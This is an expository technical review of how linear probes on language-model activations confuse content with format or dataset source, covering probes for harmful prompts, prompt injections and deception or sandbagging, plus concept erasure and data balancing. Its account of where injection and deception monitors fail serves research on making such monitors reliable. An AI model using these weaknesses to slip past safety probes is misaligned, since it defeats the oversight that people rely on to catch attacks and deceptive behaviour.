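In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-token activations of three models, each time using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The classifiers labelled at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly. GPT-4o then replaced the dangerous terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as benign.

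GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their sentence structure as well, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. For AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 99.5% on the originals, 20.6% on the harmless rewrites, and 96.0% on the paraphrases. Both the rewrites and the paraphrases were supposed to be harmless, so the change in wording caused the rise.

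These results cover harmful prompts in their original wording and harmless prompts in both original and paraphrased wording. They don't include harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way, so we can't tell whether the recovered accuracy reflects better recognition of harmlessness or a tendency to call anything in GPT-4o's style benign.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the models understand harm even if the probes don't use that understanding. Their evidence is that the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. But they measured this on the original datasets, where the probes did at least as well. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would be a fairer comparison.

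### Prompt injections and banners

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Li, Fan and Zhuang studied a probe for injections shown as banners in screenshots in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026). The probe distinguished screenshots with malicious banners from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. They then kept the banner's position, shape, font and colour, but replaced its message with gibberish, a harmless instruction or nothing.

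The probe also separated gibberish banners from clean screenshots, and it could not reliably rank malicious banners above gibberish ones. The test used only 20 pairs, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of banner. Still, the 0.998 score isn't evidence that the probe responded to what the message said, because the presence of any banner with text could have produced it.

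Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended the idea to text agents built on six open models. These probes' usual negatives come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so injections also differ from negatives in position and length. A logistic regression using only seven numbers describing the conversation, with no activations, reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the negatives were "clean twins", the same moments of the same tasks without the injection.

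Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its clean twin and with a harmless look-alike, which puts an innocent notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested attacks without their formatting and ordinary instructions to human readers. They then retrained a probe with clean conversations and look-alikes among the negatives and unformatted attacks among the positives. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models at the default threshold. New applications are those whose tools, data and tasks were absent from training.

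| Text | Should be flagged | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Unformatted attack | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

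In familiar applications, the standard probe ranked real attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.87. But its threshold came from a comparison that position and formatting made easy, so most harmless texts at the same position scored above it.

Retraining helped most with the formatting it covered. All the training look-alikes used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the retrained probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the template it had trained on. The same classifier trained on standard data flagged 92%, so some of the improvement carried over. Devbunova's four-cell probe could have the same limitation and work less well on kinds of rewrites that weren't in its training data.

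### A fixed template for deceptive answers

For the deception probes that transferred poorly from roleplaying to sandbagging, the format also changed, from free-form dialogue to structured multiple-choice answers. A follow-up experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested whether format explained the reversed rankings. It replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer and kept the original honest or deceptive label.

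The effect depended on which activations the probe averaged.

| Activations averaged | AUC on original responses | AUC on fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The template reduced the reversal in one case and caused a reversal in the other. Neither probe ranked the templated responses better than chance, so a common format did not make the probes transfer. In exploratory tests on other models, removing only the markup tags also made no meaningful difference.

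The template also removed the reasoning that had justified each label. A sentence that only states an answer isn't recognizably deceptive, so a probe that detected deception in the original wording would have lost its evidence. The question was still available to the probe. In this set, a score based only on each question's source dataset predicted the label with an AUC of 0.946, because most deceptive answers were to questions from one benchmark and most honest answers were to questions from another. This imbalance could also explain why probes trained and tested within the sandbagging set had scored 0.99 to 1.00, although nobody has shown that they used this cue.

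### How rewriting can mislead

A model that rewrites text gives it its own style. In Devbunova's four-cell data, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-format deployment texts and none of the evaluation texts. The four-cell probe could therefore have reached its 7.2% error by learning to label benchmark questions in DeepSeek-V3's style as deployment. Having DeepSeek-V3 reword the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions, without changing their format, would put its style in both classes. Testing the probe on texts rewritten by another model or by people would then show whether it still depended on DeepSeek-V3's style.

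When rewrites appear only in the test data, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the probe can't have learned to associate GPT-4o's rewriting with a label, but the style may still raise or lower the probe's scores. Rewording texts without changing their format or meaning would measure that effect.

Rewriting models also add content they weren't asked for. Some of DeepSeek-V3's benchmark-style questions included the answer. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%. Real benchmark prompts don't include the answer, so the leaked answers probably made the rewrites look less like benchmarks, especially to a probe that reads the last token. Without this cleanup, the standard probe would have looked considerably less dependent on format than it was.

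The way a dataset is built can leave subtler traces. AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Kale and Vishwanath used, has one attacker account per application and repeats its details across attacks. A probe in a familiar application could learn those details instead of the attack. But the repeated details can't explain all of the retrained probe's success, because it still ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.92 in the new applications, which had different accounts.

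The hardest part of changing the format is making sure the meaning stays the same. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the dangerous ones, which can produce nonsense, and a nonsensical request isn't clearly benign. The problem is more serious in Devbunova's rewriting, because it may make the label wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is using it, but the same query rewritten as a four-option exam question looks like a test to any reader. The label "deployment" records where the original text came from and may no longer fit the rewritten version. If it doesn't, the 94.5% partly reflects a disagreement about the label.

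*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes manual audits of all 371 rewrites to confirm that they kept the original intent. The study also used a probe's score to choose among candidate rewrites, which would make the selected rewrites a biased sample for judging the same probe.

Capability probes have an advantage here because the capability a text requires is usually visible in the text itself. Readers who don't know the original label can judge whether a rewritten problem still requires mathematics. If the problem has a definite answer, they can also check that the answer hasn't changed. For example, the answer to the painting problem should still be 30 workers, however someone rewords it.

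## What removing source information can and cannot prove

Rewriting texts is laborious and can change their meaning. Subtracting source information from their activations takes less work and leaves the texts unchanged. If a newly trained probe still works after the subtraction, it must be using something that wasn't removed. If it fails, what this means depends on whether each source had one label or both.

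### Residualisation step by step

Residualisation predicts each activation from known features of the source and keeps only what the prediction misses:

1. For each text i, list the features to remove in a vector fᵢ. This might contain the number of answer options and an indicator for each dataset, which is 1 for texts from that dataset and 0 for all others.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from these features, ĥᵢ = a + Bfᵢ, by choosing the a and B that minimise Σ‖hᵢ − a − Bfᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖².
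3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, rᵢ = hᵢ − ĥᵢ.
4. Train and test a new probe on the residuals.

With λ = 0, step 2 is ordinary least squares. A positive λ makes it ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients in B small. Suppose one number in the activation averages 9 for texts with four answer options and 5 for texts with two. If option count is the only feature, a four-option text with a value of 10 has a residual of 1.

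### The reasoning-mode study

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* applied this method to the Qwen3-14B activations described earlier, on which probes for reasoning mode and for source were both perfectly accurate. The activations came from layer 32 of 40, for 250 questions each from LogiQA, ARC-Challenge and αNLI. The reasoning-mode probe still had nearly perfect accuracy when the researchers left out αNLI, whose questions have two options, and compared only LogiQA and ARC, whose questions have four.

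The researchers then regressed out the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy at predicting both reasoning mode and source fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

### Why the drop was guaranteed

In this dataset, LogiQA supplies all the deductive reasoning examples and no others, and the other two sources each match one mode in the same way. Regressing out the source was therefore the same as regressing out the reasoning mode.

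Least squares leaves residuals that average to zero within every source. If the LogiQA residuals had a nonzero average, adjusting LogiQA's coefficient would reduce the error. Because each mode has only one source, the average residual is also zero for every mode.

A linear probe can do nothing with classes that have identical averages. The loss ℓ in logistic regression is convex, so the average loss over several scores is at least as large as the loss at their average. For a class k with nₖ texts and an average residual r̄ₖ of zero, any weights w give

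(1/nₖ) Σ ℓ(w·rᵢ + b) ≥ ℓ(w·r̄ₖ + b) = ℓ(b).

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe with zero weights, which gives every text the same answer. No other weights give a lower loss. The same argument holds with three classes, where each text has three scores. Difference in means also fails, because both averages are zero, so their difference gives no direction.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves this result for all convex losses. It also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the classes must have the same average.

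In the additive model from earlier, the average activation of a source is m + y·c + oₛ, so subtracting it removes the capability shift c along with the source offset oₛ and leaves only the noise ε. This would happen whether the probed model represented the three modes perfectly or not at all.

The proof holds exactly for ordinary least squares on the texts used to fit the regression. The study used ridge regression and five-fold cross-validation, so small differences between the averages could remain in each fold. An accuracy of 33.5% amounts to only about one more correct answer in 750 than guessing would give.

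The study therefore shows that these data can't support the claim that Qwen3-14B has separate representations for the three modes, but not that such representations are absent. The paper acknowledges that regressing out the source indicators may have removed genuine signal, and suggests regressing out only option count and response length. But LogiQA and ARC would still differ in subject and vocabulary as well as intended reasoning, so a high score would remain ambiguous.

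The paper's reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier given only the number of options also looks wrong. Only αNLI questions have two options, so the classifier should get all 250 of them right. If it labels every four-option question as LogiQA, it gets another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 33.3%, so this one was apparently not using the option count. This doesn't affect the main result, because the source indicators already contain the same information.

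### Steering against random directions

The study also tested whether the differences between modes influence the model's answers. It used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it generates text. The vector was the difference between two modes' average activations, and the study applied it to up to 15 questions that the model had previously answered incorrectly.

With steering, the model answered 40.0% of them correctly. This might suggest that the direction controls reasoning, but 20 random directions of the same length gave an average of 31.7%. The reported p-value corresponds to five random directions doing at least as well as the chosen one:

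p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The random directions show that much of the improvement could come from disturbing the model in any direction. But the experiment was too small to rule out a specific effect. With 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers, compared with just under five for the random directions. The lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the chosen direction outperformed all 20 random ones. Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret, because the difference between two modes' averages also includes the difference between their sources.

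In a separate analysis of the model's written reasoning, the researchers matched each response to the most similar of three descriptions of reasoning. The match agreed with the intended mode 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They interpret this as a sign that the model mostly uses one strategy. It could also mean that the benchmarks don't require three distinct kinds of reasoning, or that the similarity measure is too crude to distinguish them.

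### When residualisation is informative

Residualisation can distinguish the two explanations when each source has both labels. Suppose activations have two coordinates, capability and format. Source A is multiple choice, with a format value of 3, and source B is free text, with a format value of 0. Texts that require the capability have a capability value of 1, and the others have 0. The table shows the residuals after regressing out the source, for three ways of distributing the labels.

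| Texts | Activation | Each source half positive | A 90% positive, B 10% | A all positive, B all negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | (1, 3) | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A, negative | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | no such texts |
| B, positive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0) | no such texts |
| B, negative | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |

With balanced labels, the format difference disappears and the full capability difference of 1 remains. If the model didn't represent the capability, every residual would be zero. A probe's success on the residuals would therefore depend on whether the model represents the capability.

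With a 90:10 split, removing source information shrinks the average difference between positives and negatives from 1 to 0.36. In general, if the sources are equally large and a share p of A's texts and 1 − p of B's are positive, 4p(1 − p) of the difference remains, which is zero in the nested design. Most positive-negative pairs consist of a positive from A and a negative from B, and the gap within these pairs falls from 1 to 0.2. Because real activations are noisy, a gap this small could be hard to detect, so a failed probe would be weak evidence that the capability is missing.

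The reasoning-mode study regressed out response length, but length may depend on how the model reasons, so removing it could discard relevant information even in a crossed design.

### Erasing the source from new texts

Residualisation requires the source of every text, including those in the test set. If a whole benchmark is held out, the regression has no coefficient for it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids this by fitting a single transformation that can be applied to any activation:

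r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives each of the concept's classes the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible.

In one test, LEACE removed gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, for a set of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the altered activations raised the gap to 0.158.

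He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a possible explanation for such results in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They proved that if a task label and a concept are associated, erasing the concept across the whole dataset must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the concept detectable among examples with the same task label. The 90:10 column above is an example of the second outcome. Both sources have an average residual of zero, so a linear probe for the source would fail. But among the positives, texts from A are at 0.1 and texts from B at 0.9.

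He and colleagues used LEACE on data from 19,237 chest X-rays to try to hide the presence of a chest tube while keeping a collapsed lung detectable. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, detecting tubes across the whole set worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure appeared successful, but tubes were still detectable among X-rays with the same diagnosis.

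They also point out that a fully fitted linear probe scores exactly 0.5 "by construction" on the data used to fit LEACE. If a source probe scores at chance on those texts, this therefore confirms only that the calculation worked. On new texts, errors in the estimated averages can leave some source information behind.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between sources among examples with the same task label. In the two-coordinate example, this would remove the format difference of (0, 3) and leave the capability intact. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, and tubes remained about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as they were after LEACE. But it requires examples of every combination of label and concept.

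A nested dataset with several sources per label allows a weaker version that removes only the differences among sources with the same label. In the earlier three-coordinate example, this would remove length, because both classes had short and long texts. It wouldn't remove the multiple-choice format, which all of the positives and none of the negatives had.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the task in a different way. Their method, SPLICE, erases a concept z while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label y. Its transformation P must satisfy

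P·Cov(h, z) = 0 and P·Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

These conditions conflict in a nested design. The label is the sum of the indicators for the positive sources, so Cov(h, y) is a sum of columns of Cov(h, z). The first condition makes that sum zero, while the second requires it to stay unchanged. Holstege and colleagues assume that this conflict doesn't occur. They also prove that erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions when a linear classifier is retrained without a weight penalty, so switching between these erasers can't recover the lost signal.

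For the mathematics probe, erasing information about which of the 353 RepBench datasets an example came from would remove at most 352 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. Most dimensions would remain, but all the datasets would have the same average, and so would the positives and negatives.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear classifiers may still recover information that linear erasure leaves behind. In the earlier example, where one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 and +1, the classes have equal averages, but a classifier that squares the coordinate could still separate them.

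Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept, if erasing random subspaces serves as a control. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a similar control in BERT. Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced the distance between minimally different sentences by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for random erasure. These controls rule out the possibility that erasing any subspace of that size would have the same effect. But in a nested dataset, the erased directions would still mix capability with source.

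### Confounding by provenance

Researchers who pool medical records from several hospitals face a similar problem. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, define confounding by provenance as a case in which the source Z influences both the text X and the label Y:

X ← Z → Y

As in the earlier clinic example, a classifier becomes unreliable if the label rate within each source, P(Y | Z), changes after training.

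Backdoor adjustment tries to prevent this by averaging over the possible sources:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Suppose a note has a 0.6 probability of mentioning drug abuse if it came from hospital A and 0.2 if it came from hospital B, and each hospital supplies half of the notes. If the note's writing style suggests a 0.9 probability that it came from hospital A, an ordinary classifier would predict 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The adjusted prediction weights each hospital by its overall share of the notes, regardless of clues about this note's source, so it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

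Ding and colleagues tested the method on SHAC, a collection of 4,405 social-history sections from clinical notes. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. They added the source as an input to a logistic regression, then predicted each test label by averaging the model's predictions over the two possible sources. In the training sets, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive for drug abuse. The test sets had many different rates.

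The performance measure was AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged notes that are true positives) against recall (the share of true positives that the classifier flags). When positives became much more common in MIMIC, the adjustment improved AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 for classifiers using individual words and by 0.04 to 0.06 for those using sentence vectors from a language model. When the rates shifted further towards Washington, the adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02, because it discards a clue that is useful as long as the link between source and label holds.

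In a nested design, exact backdoor adjustment gives every text the same prediction, because P(y | x, z) is 1 for every positive source and 0 for every negative one, whatever the text contains. For the mathematics probe, with 900 positives and 5,400 negatives, that prediction would be 900/6,300, or about 0.14.

Tan and colleagues built their toolkit to vary the link between source and label. They measure it with the ratio

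α = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

In the main experiments, about 20% of training texts from one source and 80% from the other were labeled positive, and the test data reversed these rates. With standard training, worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of source and label, averaged 0.57 across three datasets with different sources. Repeating examples of the rarer combinations raised it to 0.64, and discarding examples of the more common ones instead raised it to 0.65. Fifteen more complex methods scored between 0.56 and 0.62, including 0.59 for invariant risk minimization.

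With standard training, accuracy before the shift poorly predicted accuracy after it. However, worst-group accuracy was almost linear in log α, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97. Researchers with crossed data can therefore estimate how well a classifier will perform at other label rates by testing it on a few artificial mixtures.

Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, used the toolkit to test prompt arithmetic. They trained one soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors, to make a model perform the task and another to make it predict the confounder, then combined the two to cancel the confounder's influence. In their hybrid version, they trained the second prompt on a linear approximation of the model around the trained task prompt.

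The table compares the hybrid with plain prompt arithmetic on GPT-2, an older language model. The scores are AUPRC on test data in which α is the reciprocal of its training value.

| Dataset | Plain, training α = 0.2 | Hybrid, training α = 0.2 | Plain, training α = 5 | Hybrid, training α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.581 | 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.413 | 0.443 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
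| Hate Speech | 0.453 | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| Civil Comments | 0.534 | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.751 |
| Amazon Reviews | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.978 |

The gain averaged 0.11 for a training α of 0.2 and 0.05 for a training α of 5. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain, because the standard deviation over five runs was as high as 0.20. The advantage disappeared on the largest model tested, Qwen3-8B, where the average AUPRC on SHAC and Hate Speech was 0.913 for the plain method and 0.912 for the hybrid.

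Sheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict the confounder from the adjusted model's activations. On SHAC and Hate Speech, these probes remained accurate even where the confounder had less influence on the model's task predictions. A classifier can therefore rely less on source information that is still present, so a successful source probe doesn't prove that a capability probe relies on the source.

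### Keeping a few principal components

If researchers cannot separate capability from source within the data, they can instead restrict which directions a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the Apollo Research roleplaying dialogues and tested them on two insider-trading sets and the sandbagging set.

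An ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.706 on the first insider-trading set, 0.874 on the second and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a subset of the top 100 components. They added components one at a time, picking the one that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new set, but still fitted the weights to the roleplaying data. With 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose to about 0.93 on the first insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the AUCs of probes trained directly on those sets.

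These figures are an upper bound on transfer because the selection used labels from the new sets. On the sandbagging set, the selection may also have favoured components that help recognise a question's source benchmark, which predicts most of its labels.

To choose components without labels from the new set, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how well that contrast was likely to generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components had an AUC of 0.881 on the first insider-trading set, which closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided selection. On sandbagging, its AUC was only 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full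 set of activations.

This approach could help with nested data because the language model adds information that the labels lack, such as that a list of answer options isn't mathematics. But a principal component can mix capability and format, in which case the two can only be kept or dropped together. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training set, and they didn't check whether the selected components influence the model's behaviour.

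## How caps, balancing and matched examples change what the probe learns

Erasure and component selection alter the activations of texts already collected. Researchers can also change the texts, or how much each one counts, before fitting the probe. Four ways of doing this are easy to confuse because each "balances" the data in some sense.

| Measure | What it changes | Does the source still determine the label in a nested dataset? |
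|---|---|---|
| Capping each source | No dataset can contribute more than a fixed number of texts | Yes |
| Weighting sources equally | Each dataset in a class counts the same, whatever its size | Yes |
| Adding sources | Each dataset supplies a smaller share of its class | Yes, if each new dataset has only one label |
| Drawing both labels from the same source | Each dataset contributes positives and negatives | No |

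The first three measures reduce how much any one dataset's peculiarities affect the probe, but a rule based only on which dataset an example came from still predicts the label perfectly.

### The effective number of sources

Under the additive model, the difference-in-means direction is c + (ō⁺ − ō⁻), where c is the capability shift and the bracket is the unwanted part. Let wₛ be the share of a class's texts that come from source s. The average offset of the positives is then

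ō⁺ = Σ wₛoₛ.

Suppose the source offsets are independent, average to zero and have the same expected squared length, r². Squaring the sum gives a term wₛ²‖oₛ‖² for each source and a cross term for each pair of sources. The cross terms average to zero because the offsets are independent, which leaves

E‖ō⁺‖² = r² Σ wₛ² = r² / n⁺, where n⁺ = 1 / Σ wₛ².

The quantity n = 1/Σw² is the effective number of sources. Five datasets of equal size give n = 5, but if one of the five supplies nearly all the texts, n is close to 1. In a nested design no source appears in both classes, so the two average offsets are independent and their expected squared lengths add:

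E‖ō⁺ − ō⁻‖² = r² (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻).

The number of texts doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling every dataset leaves all the shares, and therefore the unwanted part, unchanged.

### One large dataset and nineteen small ones

Suppose a negative pool has one dataset of 2,000 texts and nineteen of 100 each, or 3,900 texts in total. The large dataset has a share of 0.513 and each small one has 0.026. The squared shares add up to 0.263 + 0.012 = 0.275, so the effective number of datasets is only 1/0.275 = 3.6, compared with an actual count of 20.

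The table shows how caps and equal weighting change 1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻, for two or six positive benchmarks of equal size.

| Negative pool | Texts | n⁻ | Total with two positive benchmarks | Total with six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 3,900 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Cap of 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Cap of 30 | 600 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Equal weighting | 3,900 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

With two positive benchmarks, a cap of 30 discards 85% of the negatives but lowers the total only from 0.78 to 0.55. The positives contribute 0.50 of that 0.55, which no change to the negatives can affect. Adding a third positive benchmark would lower the total by another 0.17, whereas adding any number of negative datasets could lower it by at most 0.05.

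A cap of 100 already makes the datasets equal in size, so lowering it to 30 only makes the average noisier. If the text-specific noise has an expected squared length v, it adds v/600 to the squared error of the negative average with a cap of 30, v/2,000 with a cap of 100, and about v/2,100 with equal weighting. Equal weighting keeps all the texts, but the extra 1,900 help little because each text in the large dataset counts one-twentieth as much as a text in a small one. The added error is minor for difference in means. Even if v were ten times r², a cap of 30 would add only about 0.017r².

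RepBench's mathematics probe has six positive benchmarks and a broad negative pool, so its total is about 0.17, nearly all of it from the positives. For a target with only two positive benchmarks, the total can't fall below 0.50.

### Equal weights and more benchmarks in RepBench

In Li and colleagues' retrieval test on 94 targets, weighting every benchmark equally scored 0.120. Weighting every text equally scored 0.117, a difference of less than one target, and a geometric median, which limits the influence of an unusual benchmark, scored 0.116. All three exceeded the 0.095 from a single benchmark.

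Equal weighting may have made so little difference because the benchmarks were already similar in size. No target averages more than 150 texts per benchmark, and nearly half average exactly 150, which suggests that Li and colleagues capped the number of texts they took from each dataset. If the sizes are equal, the two averages are identical. The result therefore doesn't show whether equal weighting would help with datasets of very uneven size, like those in the worked example.

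The number of benchmarks mattered more. Li and colleagues took the 16 targets with at least six benchmarks and drew two separate groups of one, two or three benchmarks for each. They then tried to match each target's first group to its second among the 16 candidates, and repeated this 300 times with different draws. They scored the matches by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct match, so second place counts as 0.5.

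| Benchmarks in each group | Correct matches | Mean reciprocal rank | 1/n for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.402 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.550 | 0.33 |

Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Accuracy improved at each step on all 12 models, and the second gain was smaller than the first, as the formula would suggest. The targets and the number of candidates stayed the same, so the improvement can't be due to an easier matching task.

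However, the formula assumes that the offsets of different benchmarks are independent, and benchmarks for the same target often share a format. Suppose the expected dot product between the offsets of any two positive benchmarks is ρr² instead of zero. The cross terms no longer vanish, and the positive side becomes

E‖ō⁺‖² = r² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n⁺].

If typesetting code gives six mathematics benchmarks a ρ of 0.3, the positives contribute 0.42r² instead of 0.17r². Adding similar benchmarks can't bring this below 0.30r², however many are added, because it averages out each benchmark's peculiarities but not what they share, whether that is mathematics or typesetting.

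The same ambiguity affects the retrieval results. The 16 targets include translation between programming languages and transfer to languages with little training data. Benchmarks for either could match because of the language they are written in. New benchmarks are therefore most useful if their format differs from that of existing ones, for example if they put mathematics questions in ordinary chat messages.

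### Why a cap leaves a nested design nested

A cap limits how many texts come from each source but doesn't change which labels a source has, so a lookup table from dataset names to labels works as well after the cap as before.

A cap can even make a source-based rule easier to fit, because it leaves fewer training texts for the same number of weights.

A probe trained on a large, capped collection can still do worse on new sources. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. They capped the number of texts from each dataset, partly to prevent any one from dominating. The largest, BIPIA, supplied 15,000 and the smallest 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 on random splits. When they held out whole datasets, the five types of probe had mean AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 over the seven datasets with both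 labels. David and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned an "intent-aligned *mixture*" of what the user wanted and how the datasets looked.

They did not train an uncapped version for comparison, but we can roughly estimate the caps' effect from the published counts. The malicious texts come from 16 datasets, but their effective number is only about 6.3 because BIPIA, Mosscap and LLMail supply 63% of the texts. The harmless texts come from 20 datasets, with an effective number of about 13.7. One of these, Open-Orca, has about 3 million texts in full. Including all of them would have reduced the effective number to about 1.1, so the caps prevented a much worse imbalance.

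Seven of the 29 datasets contain both labels, so the nested formula doesn't quite apply. A more general version compares each source's share of the positives with its share of the negatives:

E‖ō⁺ − ō⁻‖² = r² Σ (wₛ⁺ − wₛ⁻)².

In a nested design, each source supplies only one class, so one of its two shares is zero and the sum reduces to 1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻. If each source supplies the same share of the positives as of the negatives, the sum is zero and the offsets cancel, even with only one source. In David and colleagues' corpus, the seven mixed datasets reduce the sum only from 0.23 to 0.21, because most of them either have very uneven labels or supply a small part of the corpus.

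### Group balancing in image and text classifiers

Researchers studied similar methods on image and text classifiers before applying probes to capability benchmarks. Their usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Each of the four combinations of bird and background is a group. Group balancing gives the groups equal weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

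*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of balancing four datasets. Average accuracy on the worst group was 73.5% with no balancing, 78.4% with rare groups sampled more often, and 78.8% with every group reduced to the size of the smallest. Reducing only the classes to equal size lowered it to 69.6%. Equalizing the number of positives and negatives therefore does not substitute for breaking the link between the label and the unwanted feature.

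In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, then replaced only its last linear layer with a new one fitted to a group-balanced sample. This amounts to training a linear probe on the network's internal features.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, original network | Worst group, after retraining |
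|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the misleading features had been useful for the most common groups.

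Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird, the image equivalent of a nested design. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network had evidently learned to represent the birds, even though its final layer relied on the backgrounds. A nested capability dataset might similarly hide a usable capability signal. But retraining the last layer to use that signal requires examples that break the match, such as waterbirds over land, and a nested dataset has none.

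Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why last-layer retraining had reportedly helped even when the new sample was as unbalanced as the original. They varied the size ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1 in both samples and found that retraining generally helped only if the new sample was better balanced than the original. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

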